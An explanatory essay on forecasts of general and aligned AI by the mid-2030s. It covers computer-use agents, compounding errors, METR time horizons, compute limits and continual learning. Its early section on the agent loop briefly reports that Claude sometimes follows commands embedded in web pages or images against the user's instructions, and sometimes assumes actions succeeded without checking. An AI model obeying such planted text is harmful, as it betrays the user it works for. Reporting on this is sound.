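# Computer-use agents and the case for aligned general AI within a decade

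## What the claim says and how a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by operating a computer itself, either through the screen, mouse and keyboard or through commands and code. In early 2025 these agents barely worked, but during 2026 they became everyday tools for many software engineers. Some forecasters expect this improvement to continue until, within about ten years, AI can learn and do almost any intellectual job. Some of them also expect that AI to be aligned with what people want.

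The claim is that an AI will be both general and aligned by roughly the mid-2030s. A general AI can learn almost any intellectual job about as well as a capable person, including from experience on the job. An aligned AI reliably tries to do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching and when it is more capable than they are. An AI could meet any one of the three conditions (generality, alignment and date) and fail the others. For example, a very able agent might pursue the wrong goal, or a well-behaved one might never get much beyond coding.

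*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a long article that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2035 above 50%. It defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The forecast does not cover whether such a system would be aligned, and the article treats human loss of control over AI as a real danger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers as early as 2027, and they think AI companies are not on track to align it. Expecting AGI soon is separate from expecting it to be aligned, and evidence that agents are improving mostly supports the first.

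### One task, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense claim for a hotel stay. The receipt is in an email and the form is on the company's accounts page. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for running its model Claude as a computer-use agent, describes the cycle that follows.

1. A program running alongside the model sends it the employee's request and a screenshot of the desktop.
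2. The model replies with a request for an action, such as a left click at a particular pixel position to open the email.
3. The program carries out the click, since the model has no direct connection to the machine, and sends back the result, usually with a new screenshot.
4. The model works from the new screenshot and requests the next action: zoom in on the receipt to read the total, switch to the form, click the amount box, type the figure.
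5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The model can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program should then stop at the first action that fails. If the click misses the amount box, the typing will go somewhere else.

Many agents run the same loop without using a screen. They send a written command to the accounts system and get text back. Developers call the program around the model, including its tools and memory, the scaffolding.

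A run ends when the model stops asking for actions, whether or not the task is complete. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and advises developers to tell it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step. It also warns that Claude sometimes follows commands that appear on a web page or in an image, even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

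### Why errors accumulate

An expense claim with several receipts might take 100 actions. If the agent gets each action right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the claim, the chance of a correct claim is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. With per-step accuracy p, the chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ, so an agent can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For an even chance of success, 90% accuracy allows about 7 steps, 99% about 69 and 99.9% about 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the length of a feasible task by ten. This is one reason agents can seem useless for a long time and then become useful rather quickly. For example, a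 20-step hotel booking succeeds about 12% of the time at 90% accuracy per step and about 82% at 99%.

The formula assumes that steps are equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. Repair changes the result a great deal. If the agent in the expense example notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step and the 100-step claim succeeds about 90% of the time. There is some direct evidence that models have got better at repairing errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from the research organisation METR, compares transcripts of 63 failed runs, about half from a version of GPT-4 and half from a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes far more often, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The sample is small and includes only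 failed runs.

Reliability also varies from step to step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named a word each turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without working through the sum in writing, even the best open model in this test fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by the planted errors.

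How agents perform over a realistic task is harder to establish. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that rule, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one, because doubling the length squares the probability. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. He withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that agents do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

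*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that these data cannot show that an agent becomes safer the further it gets into a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 10%. Average success is then about 63% at ten steps. Squaring that predicts 39% at twenty steps, but the true average is 47%, because the easier tasks keep the average up. The failure rate seems to fall with length although it is constant within every task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available reasoning models. In each one, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the *same first steps*, and longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. The simple formula still explains well why small gains in reliability matter so much, but it is poor at predicting success on a month-long project from success on an hour-long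 one.

### How the models acquire the skill

Developers build these models in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they have a neural network predict missing parts of an enormous body of text. After each prediction, they adjust the network's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that turn an input into an output, to make the next prediction a little more accurate. The network gains broad knowledge of language and of whatever people write about, but no particular tendency to finish a task.

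Reinforcement learning adds that tendency. The model attempts a problem, a check scores the outcome, and the developers adjust the model to favour whatever scored higher. According to 80,000 Hours, this did not seem to work for long chains of reasoning before 2023. Each step was too unreliable, so the models rarely reached a correct answer that could be reinforced. Once they succeeded often enough to learn from their successes, they improved quickly.

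The same procedure works for agents. A developer can set up a mock accounts system, have the model file thousands of claims in it, and check the database for the right amounts. Filing a claim is a verifiable task, meaning that software can check the result quickly and clearly. Software can't check a business strategy this way, so the training signal has to come from slower or less certain judgements by people or other AI models. One of the main disagreements about generality is how far skill at verifiable tasks carries over to work like strategy.

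### Milestones, from easier to harder

"General AI" is too vague to forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces the term AGI with narrower milestones, which also come up in most of the current debate. The table lists them in rough order of difficulty.

| Milestone | Where the line falls | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Choose research directions; nearly all work outside software |
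| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Work outside AI research |
| AGI | AI matches people at most intellectual work; authors differ on how much, and how well | Physical work, and whatever the chosen definition leaves out |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | Physical work |
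| Full automation of work | Machines can do every occupation, physical ones included | Only what people prefer to do themselves |

The AC line comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). An SAR differs from an AC in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and directions are worth pursuing. A company with an AC could run experiments much faster but would still depend on people to choose them.

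The AI Futures Project uses more exact tests for modelling. A TED-AI, for example, must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company. AGI has no fixed place in the order because its definitions vary. The definition that 80,000 Hours uses is close to TED-AI. Some authors would also count an AI that matched an ordinary office worker at most tasks, which might arrive before an SAR.

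TED-AI is harder to achieve than an SAR but may arrive soon after it, because an SAR could do the research that produces its own successors. Forecasters call this recursive self-improvement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects it to make the step from SAR to TED-AI quick. Others expect shortages of computing power to stretch the step over years. Mowshowitz also points out that some people who give a date mean when AI will affect the physical world, or when human decisions will no longer matter, rather than when a capable system will exist.

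A question's wording alone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that literally outperformed people at every task could do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably reflects how the respondents read the questions.

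### Median and most likely year

A timeline should be stated as a spread of probabilities over dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone will have arrived with 50% probability. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can easily be earlier than the median. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spread the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

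Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape. A milestone can come only a few years earlier than expected, because it can't come before today, but it can be many decades late. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Lifland has since moved these dates earlier.

Confusing the most likely year with the median has produced misleading news reports. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland explained that the team considered 2027 close to the most likely year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028. When the group released a new model months later, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians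 and reported that the forecast had moved much later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the like-for-like comparison, in which Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* argues that people should hold a very broad distribution over when AI will arrive, rather than a short or long timeline. On that view, "within ten years" is a claim about how much probability falls before the mid-2030s. Someone who puts that probability at 40% would reject the claim and someone who puts it at 60% would accept it, though they would agree about most of what matters.

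### Why the argument moved from chatbots to agents

Until about 2024, public discussion of AI progress centred on chatbots, but answering questions is a small part of a job. 80,000 Hours compares GPT-4 to a clever colleague on the first day of work who answers a question or two and then leaves the company. Somebody else has to open the files, try a fix, see that it failed and try another. An agent does those things itself, so its success or failure is better evidence of whether AI could replace a worker.

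Agents also let forecasters extrapolate from the length of task an agent can finish, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This measure has no obvious ceiling, whereas exam scores cannot exceed 100%. The work agents do best, especially coding, is also a large part of AI research, so improvements in agents might speed up further improvements.

Some prominent people then changed their minds after using AI agents. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed the agents and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

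## The argument from growing task length to general AI

Benjamin Todd's 80,000 Hours article, written in March 2025 and revised since, is probably the clearest full statement of the case for AGI by about 2030. Its argument has five steps.

1. Computing power, algorithms and training methods keep improving at something like their recent pace.
2. Agents therefore finish longer and longer tasks.
3. Long enough tasks cover most of the work people do at computers.
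4. That work includes AI research.
5. AI therefore speeds up its own development, and the remaining gaps close faster than the earlier trend would suggest.

Todd treats the conclusion as uncertain. 80,000 Hours gives rough odds of 40% that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, 30% that it arrives more slowly but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. Todd adds that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

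### What keeps improving

Companies have improved their models through larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning, better scaffolding and longer reasoning before answering. OpenAI found that o1, its first reasoning model, kept getting more accurate on coding problems as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal. Developers can train the next model to give those better answers straight away, then let that model reason for longer too. DeepMind used essentially this process to make its program AlphaZero superhuman at Go.

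Todd expects at least one more method of this kind by 2030, because researchers have found a new one every year or two. His forecast extrapolates from very few cases, but the money and talent devoted to finding the next method are still growing.

All of these methods depend on computing power and algorithms. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Better algorithms roughly triple what each unit of computation can achieve each year, so together they multiply effective computation about twelvefold a year. Todd calculates that the step from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4 took a 300,000-fold increase, and that another increase of that size would be possible by around 2028.

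The largest training runs are slightly behind that schedule. Todd's 2028 model would need about 2 × 10²⁸ calculations, roughly a thousand times as many as GPT-4. The highest estimate so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 47 times as many as GPT-4 in three and a half years, or about threefold growth a year. At that rate, a model the size of Todd's would arrive in mid-2029. Todd accepts that pretraining has grown more slowly recently, and thinks this is because companies have found better uses for their chips.

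Growth in the supply of chips has slowed too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

Any given level of AI performance also gets cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. The cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. The cost falls fastest when a score has just been reached for the first time, at about 75-fold a year, and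 the rate slows to about 4.7-fold after two years.

However, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. The two findings are compatible because a new ability tends to be expensive at first and then become cheap. Suppose an agent first completes a month-long project at a cost of $100,000, far more than a skilled person would charge. If the 13-fold rate applied, the same project would cost about $7,700 a year later. Agents make many attempts and need supervision, so their costs may fall more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions. Even so, cost seems more likely to delay AI workers by a year or two than to rule them out.

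### Extending the trend

To estimate dates, forecasters use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The figures come from METR's timed tests, mostly on software tasks. Before 2024 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the recent doubling time at 3.6 months.

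A work year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times the 16-hour horizon of March 2026. Reaching it would take almost exactly seven doublings, or about 25 months at the recent pace and 49 months at the older one. Reaching a ten-year project of 20,000 hours would take 10.3 doublings, or 37 months at the recent pace and 72 months at the older one.

A 50% chance of success is low for most jobs, so the table repeats the calculation at 80%. The 80% horizon was only about three hours in September 2026, and the calculation assumes that it doubles at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

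| Starting point | Target | Doublings | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | One work year | 7.0 | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | Ten work years | 10.3 | April 2029 | March 2032 |
| 3 hours at 80%, September 2026 | One work year | 9.4 | July 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 3 hours at 80%, September 2026 | Ten work years | 12.7 | Mid-2030 | Early 2034 |

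Even the latest date falls before the mid-2030s. The doubling time matters most, because changing it moves the dates by two to four years. Making the project ten times longer adds only one year at the faster pace and just under two at the slower one, so whether AGI requires a one-year horizon or a ten-year one matters less than it seems to.

Errors in the starting point matter even less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make the estimated horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or four months at the faster pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains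 untested, the true doubling time could be different.

The time horizons of individual models are harder to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the faster pace.

The calculation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easy. This doesn't explain the recent growth, which has come at lengths well above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty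 rises steadily with each doubling. But METR has few very long tasks, and nobody knows whether some doublings between a week and a year are much harder.

### Whether long tasks are chains of short ones

A 160-hour project might consist of converting 160 reports to a new format, at an hour each. An agent that can convert one report only needs to be more reliable to convert all 160 without a mistake. A manager could also split the work among 160 agents and finish it in an afternoon.

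Now suppose an engineer spends the same 160 hours replacing a company's accounts system. The engineer decides in the first week how the system will store invoices, and discovers in the third week that the choice was wrong. The engineer has to trace the trouble back to that decision, remember the reasons for it, and perhaps throw away two weeks of work. A test made of separate one-hour tasks would not measure this ability.

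If most long projects resemble the reports, horizons should keep growing as models get more reliable. If most resemble the accounts system, growth could slow at the lengths where the new skills start to matter. It could also speed up after that because, as Todd mentions, a model that can manage a month-long project may already have most of the skills needed for a year-long one.

The task horizon has grown from seconds to more than 16 hours without an obvious slowdown, which is some evidence that models are picking up the extra skills that longer tasks need. The evidence is fairly weak, because 16 hours is only two working days and the accounts engineer didn't discover the mistake until week three.

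### Whether any length amounts to generality

An AI system can complete long tasks in one field and still be incompetent in others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved extremely fast between 2014 and 2017, but treating its playing strength as progress towards general intelligence would have been a mistake. METR's tasks are far broader than Go, but they come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

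More recently, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's models produced over 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in the process, which 80,000 Hours estimates is equivalent to about a thousand years of human thinking. The same generation of models still can't do most office jobs. Token count is a different measure from time horizon, but this example shows that models can already sustain very long work when they can check the answer.

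General AI also does not require a very long task horizon. Few employees work for ten years without anyone checking their results. An AI with a 50-hour horizon might replace many people if it could learn any job and a manager reviewed its work every week.

Todd argues that a model able to do year-long coding tasks could probably do messier office work lasting several days or weeks, which would be close to AGI. This depends on whether AI improves at messier work as fast as it does at coding, only from a lower starting point, as Todd says METR's data suggest. If so, messy work lags coding by a fixed time. For instance, if horizons on messy work are 50 times shorter, the lag is 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the recent pace and 40 at the older one. If AI improves more slowly at messy work than at coding, the lag keeps growing, and the dates in the table are little help in predicting general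 AI.

METR's latest tests of judgement are discouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The argument could get around the lack of breadth if agents became good enough at AI research, because they might then find ways to overcome their weaknesses elsewhere. Todd thinks this could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. But AI research includes designing useful evaluations, so the failure on that task also counts against this possibility.

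### What could run short around 2030

The drivers of progress can't keep growing at their recent rates for long. Todd expects these limits to start slowing progress between about 2028 and 2032.

**Chips.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, uses about half of its most advanced capacity for them. That share can double only once more. After that, the supply depends on new factories and their lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks ASML might support only about 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 56% a year, whereas it has recently tripled each year. Over seven years, it would grow about 22-fold instead of about 2,200-fold.

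At the current rate of sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. Power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it, but building the power stations would still take years.

The evidence on whether money will be an obstacle is mixed. After studying Anthropic's expansion in August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Their spending is growing faster than that of the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A few companies can keep this up for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but once they have most of them, total production has to accelerate for them to keep growing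 at this rate. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks such an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

Revenue could pay for some of it. Leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, a figure that has more than tripled annually for over four years. If it keeps tripling, it will reach $10 trillion around 2030, which Todd guesses is roughly what a system close to AGI would earn. Demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Sevilla (2026) in *Is a compute crunch coming?*. However, revenue can only grow a hundredfold if the models become far more useful, so the revenue trend isn't independent evidence that they will.

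Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs a growing research workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Todd thinks this kind of growth can last until the end of the decade, but probably not far into the 2030s unless AI can do the research.

Todd estimates that if growth in computing power and the workforce both slow sharply, progress that used to take two years would take five to seven. Developers would then try out fewer new capabilities each year, so the annual chance of reaching AGI would fall. This is the basis for the argument that AGI will come either before the slowdown or much later.

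A slowdown in progress would delay long tasks more if horizons are doubling more slowly to begin with. Suppose horizons keep doubling at their present pace until the end of 2028, and each doubling then takes three times as long. If horizons now double every 3.6 months, agents would be able to do year-long tasks before the slowdown begins and ten-year projects at the end of 2029, eight months later than without it. If they double every seven months, the slowdown would delay year-long tasks from 2030 to the end of 2032, and ten-year projects from 2032 to 2038.

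"Much later" is still an exaggeration for some of these cases. Growth of 50% a year is fast for most industries, and if AI is nearly good enough in 2029, a few years of slower growth might suffice. Todd's 30% probability of a slower arrival before 2036 covers this possibility.

### The case against AGI by 2030

Todd also gives what he considers the strongest argument against his view. On this argument, AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks, including much of maths and coding, but most professional jobs consist largely of long, messy work that depends on knowing a lot about a particular organisation. Such work is rarely verifiable, so it provides little feedback for reinforcement learning, and the internet contains few records of people doing it.

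Software engineers, for example, spend much of their time deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and understanding existing code. If coding takes half of their time and AI makes it ten times faster, their total output rises only about 1.8-fold, because the other half of the job then takes up almost all of the day.

If long tasks turn out not to cover most computer work, the inputs may not keep growing either, which could undermine the rest of the argument. Once AI has automated the checkable work, revenue could stop growing. Free models would catch up with the paid ones and reduce profits, investors would put in less money, and progress would slow before anyone solved the harder problem.

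The main reply is that models are improving at messy tasks too. Some of the skill they learn on checkable problems carries over. For example, o1 got better at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. Developers can also have one model grade another's work, since judging a business strategy is easier than inventing one. Models are still worse than people at some of this grading, such as scoring philosophical arguments, which weakens the reply. But a grader can be useful in training without matching the best people, and companies can pay experts to supply the judgements that models get wrong.

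Other objections concern experience that a model can't get in a data centre. Innovation may depend on trying things across the physical economy, which would require robots and wide deployment. Some jobs may take years of real data to learn, and models may need a breakthrough before they can learn from experience as employees do. Governments might also slow the technology deliberately. Todd thinks AI developers could eventually overcome most of these obstacles, but that the obstacles could delay AGI until the late 2030s. That delay would make forecasts of AGI by 2030 wrong, along with forecasts of AGI within ten years.

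## The objection that current models do not learn on the job

Employees become useful over months, as they get feedback and find out how their company works. A language model's weights, the parameters that training adjusted, normally stay fixed after release, and anything the model works out in one session is gone by the next unless another program has stored it. Such a model lacks continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training. Without it, an agent could finish very long tasks and still not be a general learner, because it would be about as good on its hundredth day in a job as on its first.

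### Patel's essay of June 2025

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote the best-known version of this objection. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work, to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him one passage at a time. Short tasks with text in and text out should suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10. The bigger problem was that they did not get better with use. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, and nobody had to build a training exercise for each part of their job.

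The models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its first few suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. By the next session, it had lost this improvement. Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes better instructions for the next one, though no instructions will make someone who has never touched a saxophone play it well on the first try.

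Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had argued on Patel's podcast that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled. But Patel also thought that the effects would be enormous if models could learn on the job. Copies of one model could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned, which might amount to superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms.

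The essay also doubts that reliable computer use was near. Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an agent to do their taxes and it would find the receipts, chase missing invoices by email and submit the form. Patel gave three reasons for betting against them:

- An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can score the result, and processing screenshots is expensive, so each round of training costs more.
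- The internet holds a vast amount of text but no comparable record of people operating computers.
- Simple ideas take a long time to get working. By Patel's count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, although training a model on checkable maths and coding problems sounds easy.

He then gave two forecasts on which he would take an even bet. By 2028, AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his channel and preferences as well as a human editor would.

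Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel about continual learning, but that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence against Patel's view.

### How the predictions stand in December 2026

Neither of Patel's dates has arrived, and there seems to be no published test of an agent doing a firm's taxes. The nearest evidence comes from the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), which scored its own forecasts in August. According to the blog, it was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, although every component seemed within reach. Organising a wedding for 100 was still far off. A small firm's taxes probably fall between the two in difficulty, since they involve more paperwork than a party but fewer people to negotiate with than a wedding.

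The Anthropic researchers' forecast of the end of 2026 therefore looks too early, and Patel's forecast of 2028 still looks reasonable. If computer use had kept pace with software, the 16-hour time horizon of March 2026 would have reached 40 hours, a full working week, by about August.

Patel has since changed his explanation for the slow progress. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview about AI and mathematics, he points out that the result of a computer task is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether a parcel is on its way. The difficulty is practising the same task thousands of times. A developer can copy a software project into hundreds of identical containers, let the model try a different approach in each, and see which one worked. Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, and building replicas of every website takes a lot of labour. Current training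 methods need this repetition because models learn so little from each attempt.

There is less to report on the 2032 prediction. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, from September, describes an agent that matches Patel's notes to the right moments in a rough cut, but even in this advertisement a human editor makes the cuts.

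### Longer context and written notes

The simplest remedy is to put more into the model's context, meaning everything it can take in at once. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz suggests Patel could have started each session with good examples of his own edits. This would probably have fixed much of the essay problem. The approach works less well for experience that is hard to put into examples. A context also eventually fills up, and coding agents then condense it into a summary. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

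*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models gain from experience. It contains sequences of related problems in six fields, each with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names and prices stored in inconsistent units. The agent is rewarded for using fewer queries, so it should do better as it learns the layout. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

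Each system attempted every problem twice, once with its earlier experience and once from a fresh start. The gain is the improvement from experience as a share of the maximum possible improvement. If a system scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience, its gain is 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

| System | Model | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full history kept in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
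| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Full history kept in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

The models did learn something, but they achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The best system improved clearly at sales prediction but barely at poker or working in an unfamiliar codebase. Elaborate memory systems were no better than keeping everything, and some were much worse. Agents often kept an early wrong belief after feedback contradicted it.

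Asawa and colleagues also measured forgetting, using the first problem after each change of conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing useful, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written notes carried over the most but was slower to pick up new information.

Written memory can still help a lot where the work is repetitive and someone corrects the mistakes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with an external memory of outcomes and corrections. With Mistral Large, these agents succeeded in a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. They also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. The stored lessons still worked when the researchers moved them to a different model, which is an advantage over knowledge stored in one model's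 weights.

A larger test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), is closer to real jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one role. In one task, an engineer maintaining a processor design lists the relevant bug fixes, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes the notice to customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it could revise once after feedback, and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks.

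These figures may understate how well the agents learn, because every assignment an agent never reaches counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5 passed 103 of the 120 first assignments, and 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth assignments that it reached. Its pass rate did not decline steadily, though the tasks in which it reached the fifth assignment are probably the easier ones. The grading is also strict, since a submission fails if it misses any one of about 27 requirements.

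More importantly, nobody ran the same agents with their memory wiped before each task, so the test can't separate learning from ordinary competence. The software around the model did make a big difference, since six models averaged 28% in one program and 17% in another.

### Changing the weights

If notes are not enough, developers can change the model itself. The slower method is to collect records of the model's work in deployment and periodically retrain it on them. In a reply to Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo described starting with a weekly training run on recent data from real jobs, then moving to a daily one, and later to something more elegant. The faster method is to update the weights while the model is working.

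Both methods risk catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new skill damages old ones because the same weights store both. Repeated retraining also takes a lot of computing power. A bad update is harder to remove than a wrong note because, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), there is no reliable way to undo the update.

Recent experiments suggest that forgetting is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show one copy of a model an expert's demonstration, then train a second copy, which doesn't see the demonstration, to respond as the first would. The second copy practises on its own attempts instead of imitating someone else's text, and training changes it less. It learned new tasks better than with ordinary imitation training, forgot much less, and picked up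 several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar advantage when the new task was coding and the old abilities included following instructions and general knowledge.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) updated a model's weights during deployment, when an agent gets only one try at each situation. Their system stored past attempts and trained the model on them repeatedly. On an adversarial task, the updated model applied more of what it had learned to later situations, and forgot less, than a model that kept its experience in context. This is the most direct evidence that updating weights can work better than keeping experience in context, but it comes from a single task. None of these experiments followed a model through months of varied work.

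Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so he has a stake in being right about this.

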